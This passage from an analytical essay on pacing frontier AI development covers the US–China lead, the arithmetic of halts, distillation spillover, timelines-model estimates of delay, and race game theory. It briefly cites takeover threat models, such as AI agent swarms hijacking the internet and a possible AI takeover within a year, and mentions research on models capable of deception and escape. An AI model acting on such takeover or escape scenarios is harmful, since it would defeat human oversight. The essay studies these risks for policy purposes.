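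A 3% gap is compatible with a lead of several months. On Epoch's index, 3% of 174 is about five points, or more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. This conversion is only rough because the percentages come from other tests. Mozilla reported a similar lag for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

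By late November the gap had apparently stopped shrinking and begun to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months and attributed it partly to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying. The new American models released that month would also have widened any measured gap. America's larger share of computing power is some reason to expect the gap to last. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, against about 10% to China.

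The best Chinese labs were probably four to twelve months behind at the end of 2026, with the middle of that range more likely than the ends. This gap is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, if Chinese labs slowed somewhat while closing it.

### Halting for just under the lead

If a halt shrinks the leader's lead, the natural plan is to keep the lead until a halt would be most useful. Scott Alexander described this idea as the "surgical pause" in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. He contrasted it with the simple six-month pause proposed in an open letter that year, a proposal none of the debaters was willing to defend.

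The surgical version of a pause starts just before the first dangerous models, because research on keeping AI under control works better when researchers have more advanced models to study. It lasts slightly less than the lead. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of creating dangerous AI and China is two years away, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years. This gives it nearly the longest possible time for research and preparation while still letting it arrive first. A single leading lab could do this without consulting anyone, though it could gain more time if others joined.

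A surgical pause requires the leader to know when it is on the verge of danger and how long its lead is. Alexander acknowledges that the leader may not know either, and supporters of the pause advise caution about both.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That puts the start of the danger between March and September 2027, a six-month window about as long as the low estimate of the American lead over China. A country with that lead that halted for six months in March would have lost it by September. If the danger began only then, the halt would have ended just as it was needed.

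Developers may not recognise the point when they reach it. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities, but it did not know that Astra had them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

There may also be no single point at which models become dangerous. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. This is less alarming than finding unknown flaws, but it is still dangerous, and a follower's model did it. A leader that waits to stop until its models are on the verge of danger may find that its followers'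 models already have some dangerous capabilities.

The second unknown is how far behind the nearest rival really is. A lab that believes it is four months ahead might halt for three and a half. If the rival has a finished model in testing and is only two months behind, it will be six weeks ahead when the halt ends. After Fable 5.2, a cautious lab would have to assume that it had hardly any lead over its closest domestic rival, which would limit its surgical pause to a few days.

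The leading American labs would have more time for this plan if they acted together, since their followers would then be mostly Chinese. But Lifland thinks even this lead is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he thinks most of the work would remain undone even if the labs used the lead perfectly. People who think the problem is easier, including Amodei, would expect to get more done in the same few months.

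### The arithmetic of a shrinking lead

A simple formula gives the effect of a complete stop:

remaining lead = lead − (length of halt × follower's relative speed)

The relative speed is the follower's speed during the halt as a share of its usual speed, so it is 100% if the follower carries on as before. If a leader that is four months ahead halts for six weeks, or about 1.4 months, a follower at full speed makes up all 1.4 months and the lead shrinks to about 2.6 months. If the follower slows to 70% because it has less to learn from the leader, it makes up only about one month and the lead shrinks to about 3.0 months.

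| Follower's relative speed | Lead left after a six-week halt | Halt after which the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 2.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 100% | 2.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 70% | 3.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months | 8.0 months |

The follower's relative speed makes little difference in a six-week halt. Even if the follower slowed to half its usual pace, the leader would keep only three weeks more of its lead than if the follower had not slowed. Relative speed matters a great deal in a long halt, because halving the follower's speed doubles the time the leader can stay stopped before the follower catches up.

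The effect of a halt depends largely on the size of the lead. An American lab that is 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs would still be 4.6 to 10.6 months ahead after a six-week halt, even if the Chinese labs did not slow at all. But it would fall behind an American rival that had been level with it.

The formula assumes that the leader stops completely, which no lab did in 2026. If a leader keeps advancing at half the follower's usual speed, a six-week halt shortens its lead by only three weeks. The relative speed can also exceed 100%, for example if the leader's researchers or customers move to the follower.

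### What followers take from the leader

Whether a follower slows when the leader stops depends on how much of its progress it owes to the leader, which is called spillover. Amodei accepts that there is some spillover, writing in the second of his two essays on pacing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right, stopping should remove some of that acceleration.

Followers get the clearest benefit from training on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. When DeepSeek released R1, it also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models from other companies. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 73% of the problems on a mathematics competition exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with a long course of reinforcement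 learning, without R1's examples, the model solved 47%.

Followers have done this to the leading labs on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 20 times as many exchanges as the examples DeepSeek had used for its smaller models, although many of them may have been of little use. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A follower that quick would very soon notice if the leading labs stopped releasing new models.

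If a leading lab halted training, a follower that copies its models would not run out of material at once. The leader's existing models would still be on the market, and a follower several months behind would have several months' worth of abilities left to copy. Its progress would slow mainly as it caught up. Copying can more easily bring a follower level with a halted leader than move it ahead. DeepSeek made a related point about its own results, writing that distillation is cheap and effective but that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and larger training runs.

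Labs can cut off this spillover without halting anything. Anthropic restricts the use of its models by people who appear to be building rival ones. According to Towards AI's *TAI #209*, the restriction was not visible when Fable 5 launched, but Anthropic apologised on 11 June and began openly blocking suspect requests or passing them to the older Opus 4.8. RogerDearnaley, the commenter on StanislavKrym's post, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese labs have begun to fall behind as a result. Ahmed's list of causes supports this, but it also includes export controls, so harder distillation can't explain all of the lead's growth from about four months to as many as nine. The two figures also come from different measurements.

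A leader that guards its outputs well should have a longer lead, because its followers have to do more of the work themselves. But followers who already do the work themselves will hardly slow down when the leader stops. The crackdown of 2026 gave the leading labs a longer lead, but it probably also reduced how much a halt would slow Chinese labs.

Publications help followers less than they once did, because the leading American labs disclose little about how they train their best models. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek still matched many of o1's results within about four months, then published its own method, which the American labs could read too. Just knowing that long reasoning worked seems to have helped DeepSeek. If a leading lab halted, its followers would get no new hints of this kind from it, but they could still use what they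 had already learned.

Products are even easier to imitate, because a company has to show a product to sell it. Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run code on a programmer's computer, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google followed with Gemini CLI in June. A rival that copies a product can avoid guessing what customers want, but copying does much less to improve its underlying model. A rival with no new products to copy would therefore probably lose sales before it lost capability.

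Labs can gain rivals' unpublished knowledge by hiring their researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new superintelligence lab, and made Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, its chief scientist. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large would suggest that Meta valued what they knew. Yet more than a year later the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so hiring on this scale did not close the gap quickly.

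A halt could increase this spillover at first, because researchers who left over it would take what they know with them. Researchers hired from the lab later would bring less new knowledge, because the lab would be making fewer discoveries.

The theft of model weights is the hardest spillover to judge, because victims may not know about it and have little reason to disclose it. There is better evidence for the theft of other secrets. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Such documents might help a follower build faster, but stolen weights would remove much of the lead in a day, because the thief would have the leader's finished model.

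The formula leaves out sudden losses like this. A halt gives a thief more time to steal the leader's best model before a better one replaces it, but the leader can also use that time to improve its defences, as Anthropic intends to do. If the new defences prevented a theft that would have cut the lead by months, the halt would have protected more of the lead than it used up.

### Why a close second loses little

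Overall, the spillovers are most useful to labs some distance behind the leader. A lab that is level with the leader on most tasks has few abilities left to copy. It has its own research programme, large data centres and unreleased models, and can use those models to help build the next ones. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would lose a competitor and an occasional source of ideas, but it would still have nearly everything it uses to make progress.

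The history of the two labs suggests the same thing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared their separate records on Epoch's index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. If spillovers between close rivals were large and fast, Anthropic would probably have sped up much sooner. It evidently benefited little from OpenAI's acceleration for about a year, then caught up and went ahead when its own progress sped up.

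The labs may still have learned from each other despite the delay. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later speed-up came from the same advance in large-scale reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's example may well have encouraged it. But an influence that takes a year to show up would make no visible difference during a six-week halt.

A follower can also learn from more than one leader. Suppose that 30% of a Chinese lab's progress comes from three American labs in equal parts. If one of them stops, the Chinese lab loses at most a third of this help, so it continues at 90% of its usual speed or more. It may lose less than a third because it can send its questions to the other two. Its speed could fall to 70% only if all three stopped, and only after it had used up what they had already released. The 70% in the earlier calculation is therefore probably too low for a halt by one lab, but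 more plausible for a long halt by all three.

No one has measured these shares, and the halts of 2026 were too short and partial to reveal them. Chips may limit Chinese labs more than ideas do, and a halt in training at Anthropic does not delay the chips another lab is waiting for. A lab deciding whether to halt alone is safest assuming that its closest rival will continue at close to full speed.

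### When progress speeds up

The formula also assumes the follower's usual speed stays the same. If progress is accelerating, a lead of four months at today's speed will last less than four months. Suppose the follower's speed doubles every six months. It would then close the gap in about 3.3 months, so a leader that paused for just under four months, as the surgical pause recommends, would resume work behind the follower.

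The estimated lead in time can also shrink while the lead in capability stays the same, because faster followers need less time to close the same gap. If the leader stops, a five-point lead on a capability index lasts a little over four months when followers gain 14 points a year, but only about two months when they gain 28. A leader that tracks only the five-point gap may feel safe even though it could now stop for only half as long before being caught. A lab planning a halt would therefore need to know its followers' current speed at least as well as their latest scores, and the speed is harder to find out.

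The weight this deserves depends on whether the acceleration will continue. Unlike Amodei, nostalgebraist doubts that AI's growing role in research is the main cause, because each lab doubled its pace only once, at a different time, and progressed at a roughly constant rate before and after. If that pattern holds, the simple formula will work well enough for labs that have already sped up. But a leader that stopped could still be badly surprised by a follower that had not yet done so. If the follower then doubled its pace, it would close a four-month gap in two months.

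## How much delay a halt buys, and what the time is worth

The formula for the remaining lead subtracts the full length of a halt from the lab's lead. But no lab stopped completely in 2026, and a lab that stops part of its work for six weeks may lose far less than six weeks of its lead. For the same reason, it may delay dangerous models by far less than six weeks.

The six weeks are the nominal delay. The effective delay is how much later a given capability arrives because of the halt. The AI Futures Project defines pacing in these terms, as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Even a long effective delay helps only if people use it to finish work that makes the coming models safer and that they would not otherwise have finished in time.

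### How six weeks can shrink to a few days

If a lab postpones the pretraining of its next model, as Anthropic did in November, and changes nothing else, its researchers can use the chips set aside for the run to test algorithms, prepare training data or give an existing model more reinforcement learning. The people who would have managed the run can help them.

The lab also keeps its best existing model, so during a six-week delay the researchers miss only the extra help the next model would have given them. If that model would have made their research 10% faster, they lose about four days of progress.

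The lab then uses whatever it learns during the halt in the postponed model, which should turn out better than the one it would have trained in November. This is part of the overhang, the build-up of methods, data and chips during a halt that allows faster progress after it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that labs test each new model for a minimum period before using it. The proposal lets a lab train its next model during the wait, partly to avoid the overhang of algorithms that a delay in training would create.

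*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as chips or labour, or makes the lab use its inputs less efficiently. Postponing a training run mostly changes the order in which a lab uses its chips. Anthropic did reduce its labour input, though, by moving staff to safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 people moved from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference.

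An example with invented numbers shows how a rebound works. A lab that normally makes one week of progress per week stops pretraining for six weeks, but three quarters of its research continues because it doesn't depend on pretraining. When the halt ends, the lab has 4.5 weeks of progress ready to use. The data and tested plans it has built up also let it work 10% faster for the next ten weeks. By week 16 it has made 4.5 + 11 = 15.5 weeks of progress, so the six-week halt has set it back by half a week.

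The effective delay is different for each capability, depending on when it was due:

| Due without the halt | Arrives with the halt | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Week 6 | 5 weeks |
| Week 3 | Week 6 | 3 weeks |
| Week 6 | Week 7.4 | 1.4 weeks |
| Week 16 | Week 16.5 | 0.5 weeks |

The halt mainly delays what the lab was about to achieve. If the lab had stopped all its research as well, it would have had no accumulated progress to draw on. Even with the same rebound, it would have been five weeks behind in week 16 rather than half a week.

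A complete halt can leave an overhang too, because chips the lab had already ordered keep arriving. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a lab that stopped everything for six weeks would restart with about 13% more computing power than before. A year after the halt began, it would have 2.8 times as much as when it stopped. If its speed rose in proportion, which is probably too generous, it could then do the six weeks of missed work in a little over two weeks.

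However, a complete halt keeps more of its effect as labs rely more on AI for their research. A lab's models do not improve during the halt, so a lab that depends on them for its speed resumes at the speed it had before. This applies much less to a halt in pretraining alone, because researchers can keep improving existing models.

### The modelling of December 2026

The day after Amodei announced the delay, Lifland published estimates of what it would achieve. They came from a computer model of AI progress that the AI Futures Project described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The three-stage model simulates how quickly AI gets better at AI research, given a supply of computing power and human labour.

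In the first stage, AI takes over more and more of a lab's coding, until it could replace the entire coding staff. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers in taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself. Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last if AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, progress slows until the lab gets more chips. Improvements in coding help less and less because the lab runs short of computing power for experiments.

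In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their timelines model so that a lab has to train a new AI before its software improvements take effect (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Before that, a delay in training could hardly have affected the model's results.

Lifland measured most of the delays against two milestones, the superhuman AI researcher and AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a more distant milestone. Larsen and Dean estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power that labs may spend on making models more capable.

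| Measure | Capability postponed | Effective delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
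| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities, from January 2027 | Start of rapid self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

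Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The 2 to 3 days lost to the pretraining delay are 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A lab would lose about that much if the postponed model would have made its research 5 to 7% faster than the existing one, which seems plausible for a single new model.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. It may leave out some of what a lab learns only from a large training run, and a simulation that postpones one run would not count the roughly 100 people Anthropic moved to other work. Even three times the estimate would be little more than a week.

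A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by 37 days. It has more effect than a single six-week delay because the lab repeats it for every new model. Each wait slows research slightly, so the next model arrives later and is then held back as well. The losses also grow because later models do more of the research, so the lab gives up more by not using them.

The delay is this short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. He assumed, optimistically by his own account, that there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and no progress or overhang during any of the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. With six generations, the 37 days would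 mean that each 14-day wait gained only about six days.

A longer wait delays superintelligence more in total but less per day of waiting. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 14-day wait postpones it by about 2.6 days, while extending the wait to 60 days adds about 1.9 days of delay per extra day.

Even these gains depend on how the law or the lab defines a new model. Lifland made what he calls a generous assumption, that the wait of 60 to 90 days would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab might stay below that threshold by improving its models in small steps. annawang's rule would prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered another wait.

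The cap achieves more because it reduces the computing power available for research from the first day. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab spends 64% of its computing power on research to make models more capable, so a 15% cap would remove more than three quarters of the computing power used for that research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect that a cap would slow progress immediately, but that requiring labs to use only older models for research would do more over the long term. They would prefer to combine the two.

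Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He was comparing the nominal delay with an American lab's usual lead, and by that standard it is long. But how far a lab falls behind its rivals depends on the effective delay. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's effective delay was only days, so the halt took little from its research lead but also gained little time. Anthropic may lose more in sales while it has no new generation of models to offer.

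### How far to trust the estimates

The AI Futures Project based some of the model's numbers on data and guessed the rest by intuition. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, wrote in 2025 that he trusted it less on how fast self-improvement would go than on when self-improvement would begin, and that he did not trust it that much on the date either. The model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight, which puts the nearly complete automation of AI research in late 2032.

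More recent evidence points the other way. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

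ronbodkin's variant shows how much can depend on one assumption. In the original model, AI gets better at every part of research taste at the same rate. ronbodkin supposes that it improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in practice, because this skill is hard to test and therefore hard to train. The change moves the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That is 20 months, about five times what Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

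The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates, because each delay is the difference between two simulations that share most of their errors. The estimates would still be off if the simulations are wrong about how much each new AI speeds up research. If a new AI helps researchers only slightly more than the old one, a waiting period slows them very little. A delay in pretraining would set them back more than Lifland's 2 to 3 days if progress depends more on large training runs than on clever experiments.

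They also don't apply when only one of two level labs waits, because the other would still reach each milestone on the original date.

### How much time safety work needs

Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, but he is now optimistic about what an extra year or two could achieve. He thinks alignment researchers could use the time to study today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

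Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about a third of a year, and Anthropic's own 14 days by about a tenth. Both are well short of the delay Amodei considers valuable. However, the agency he wants could lengthen the wait substantially, and his proposed law would also control the pace of frontier development in other ways. Larsen and Dean's cap would reach the lower end of his range, but they think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

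Lifland thinks the work needs many years because he does not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up alignment research, as the companies hope. He calls their plans to do this "nebulous".

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. If a year of work cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, Amodei could fairly say it had greatly reduced the risk, but Lifland would still oppose going ahead. Amodei also writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland takes him to mean that this is feasible with only a domestic slowdown, which Lifland disputes.

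The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If they are enough, each extra month of testing and repair removes some risk, so even a short delay is worth having. But if alignment still needs a discovery that nobody can schedule, a four-month delay will probably end before anyone makes it.

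Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the only sensible choice is to stop. He writes that three extra months of life would normally delight him, but that Anthropic could instead give up building something that might kill everyone. Amodei could reply that a slower driver has more time to spot the edge. Whether that helps depends on how thick the fog is, and Häggström describes it as too thick.

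The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and also wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The halts of 2026 support Amodei on a narrow point, that a short halt can be long enough to fix a known fault. OpenAI tightened its security within 11 days. That example is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has a list of the faults to fix. Lifland has the better case on that larger problem, since Amodei gives no reason to think one or two years would be enough to make the risk very small.

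### Time, chips and newer models

Some safety work takes calendar time that extra chips would hardly shorten. A lab that wants to protect its weights has to rebuild its systems, check them and train its staff. The public and its representatives need time to decide how they want people to use AI, which Amodei counts among the benefits of pacing. annawang also points out that problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory are harder to find in a short test, and suggests testing for at least 10 days, a minimum that might rise to 90 as models become more capable.

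The nominal delay matters for work that has to be ready before a particular model exists. Anthropic has at least six more weeks to strengthen its defences before it creates a new generation of weights that someone could steal. Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days does not measure this benefit. The company's existing weights still need protection, and they may become more valuable if Anthropic keeps improving those models.

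Monitoring, large experiments with training methods and safety research by AI agents all depend heavily on chips. A lab can do more of this work without halting anything by moving chips from elsewhere. In Larsen and Dean's example, the lab uses 4% of its computing power for research that does not make models more capable. It could double that share by diverting one sixteenth of the computing power it uses for capabilities.

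*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking these chips from customers and taking them from capability research. Both give safety research the same amount of compute, but taking the chips from capability research also delays each new capability, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for it. However, the world then spends longer at each level of capability, so any danger at that level lasts longer. A lab that halts with a risky model in daily use has the same problem.

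In Gan's baseline case, a lab moves chips from customers to safety work, mostly early on, without delaying any capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one additional percentage point.

If that is right, a lab could get most of the benefit by serving its customers less, without slowing down. But the result depends on how much safety a given number of chips produces, and Gan had to assume that rate. The model also includes a regulator that limits how much customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed, so it does not test a long halt. A 51% chance of catastrophe would in any case be a strong argument for doing more.

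Research on deception, escape and other dangerous behaviour needs models that are capable of it. A halt in pretraining delays new models for safety researchers too. They get six more weeks with the old models, but they may run out of useful things to learn from them.

A waiting period suits alignment research better than a halt does. Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so alignment researchers can use a new model immediately. This gives them a two-week head start over capability researchers, which is enough for a round of tests but too short for most research projects.

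### When to start again

A halted lab can resume on a fixed date, after passing a test, or when a rival gets too close. Whether the delay is worth anything can depend on which of these conditions the lab chooses.

A fixed end date is the simplest rule. Staff, customers and rivals can plan around it, and nobody inside the company can shorten the halt by arguing that the model looks safe. But the date may arrive before the work is finished. Suppose a lab halts for six weeks to do ten weeks of work. If it is working through a list of security repairs, the lab will have made 60% of them and will be safer than before. If it is studying whether a new alignment method holds up, it may not yet have learned anything it can rely on.

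Ending the halt when the lab passes a test ties the halt to its purpose. Christiano's pause would end this way, once alignment and security were much better. But a lab that writes and marks its own test is under commercial pressure to pass it, and an honest lab may not pass for years. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. A single lab could easily end up in that position if it waited to pass a hard test while its rivals went ahead. Leicht sees more promise in adjusting the speed of development to how well security and society are keeping up.

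The third rule uses a rival's progress as the signal to resume. The surgical pause works this way, and so does Lifland's fallback plan. He wants the United States to pause and negotiate with China first. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The rule protects the lead, but the rival's speed determines how long the halt lasts, however much safety work remains.

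OpenAI's rule in September depended on its own confidence in its safeguards, which is a vague test. The conditions it had set in August for its largest reinforcement learning run were somewhat more specific because they included results from smaller runs.

Anthropic will start its next pretraining run in January at the earliest, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). OpenAI could resume as soon as it felt confident, whereas Anthropic cannot restart before January without breaking its word. Its 14-day waiting period has only a time limit and no safety condition.

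Both companies judge for themselves whether they have done enough. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says their role includes verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. They might notice if Anthropic lowered its standard in January to start the run. A stricter rule would let outsiders decide when a halt ends, but a lab that halted alone would then give that decision to people who would not suffer the consequences if it fell behind.

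## Whether rivals would stop too

If one of two equally advanced labs halts, dangerous capabilities still arrive on the original date unless the other lab stops too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, predicts the other lab's choice from how that lab ranks four outcomes: both labs halt, both race, it races alone, or it halts alone.

### Two rankings of the same outcomes

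In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would most like to race while the other halts. The first number in each cell is the lab's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its rival does, the lab gets one more point by racing: 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, even though both halting would have given them 3 each. Axios described the American labs' situation this way in July 2026.

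In an assurance game, each lab would rather halt with the others than race alone. A lab might have this preference if it thought racing could end in a disaster that would harm it too.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the better choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival halts:

payoff from halting = 4*p*

payoff from racing = 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

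Halting is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. A lab that wants a joint halt will therefore still race if it expects its rival to race. The threshold rises if being left behind is worse. If halting alone were worth −2 instead of 0, the lab would have to be more than 75% sure that its rival would halt for halting to be better.

### What a visible first move changes

The analysis so far assumes that neither lab knows what the other has chosen. If one lab halts publicly, its rival can choose knowing that. In the assurance game, the rival then gets 4 by halting and 3 by racing, so it halts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 3 by halting and 4 by racing, so it races and the first lab gets nothing.

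The first lab does not know which ranking its rival has. Suppose it has the assurance payoffs and thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival has them too. If the first lab races, the rival will race as well, and the first lab gets 1. If it halts publicly, it gets 4 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so it should halt if *q* is above one quarter. Even a lab with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs would gain from halting first if *q* were above one third, because it would get 3*q* on average instead of 1. But it would have to bind itself to stay halted, or the rival would expect it to start racing again as soon as the rival stopped.

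### Halts that a lab can withdraw

Halting first is also less risky because a lab can resume racing. Suppose a lab in the prisoner's dilemma halts for two rounds, one for its rival to notice and one for the rival to respond. If the rival keeps racing, the lab resumes too, having lost two points. If the rival joins in the second round and both stay halted for ten rounds, the lab loses one point in the first round and then gains two per round, for a net gain of 19. The attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above 2 in 21, or about 10%.

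The rival might join because it expects the halt to end if it cheats. By cheating it would get 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With a probability *d* that each round leads to another, staying halted is at least as good when

3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which works out as *d* ≥ 1/3. In a race towards AI that improves itself, though, one round may decide everything that follows. If a rival could win outright during the two trial rounds, the first lab could not simply go back to where it was.

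Short and partial halts avoid most of this danger. If a lab loses only days of progress by delaying pretraining for six weeks, as Lifland estimates, it can risk a delay even when rivals are unlikely to stop too. But rivals learn little about a lab's intentions from a halt that slows it so little.

### When one holdout is enough

Anthropic has at least four American rivals trying to build frontier AI: OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If a halt succeeds only when all four also stop, and each decides independently, a lab that needs a 50% chance of success needs each rival to be about 84% likely to halt, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. With one rival, 50% would be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this problem to the "unilateralist's curse", which it describes as the least cautious actor determining the outcome.

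Rivals are more likely to stop if the labs' decisions are linked. An alarming accident could persuade several at once, and each lab that stops makes it easier for the next. Suppose one lab halts, a second will halt if one other has, and a third will halt if two others have. All three then stop. But if the second lab also waits for two others, the first halts alone. The labs are almost equally willing to stop in both cases, and an outsider could hardly tell beforehand which case applied.

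It also matters who holds out. A holdout that is a year behind cannot undo a six-week halt, whereas one that is level can.

### Racing to the precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each developer can trade safety for speed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

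A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its precautions slightly, a team raises its chance of winning by 1/*µ* for each unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

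*se* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams are completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
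|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
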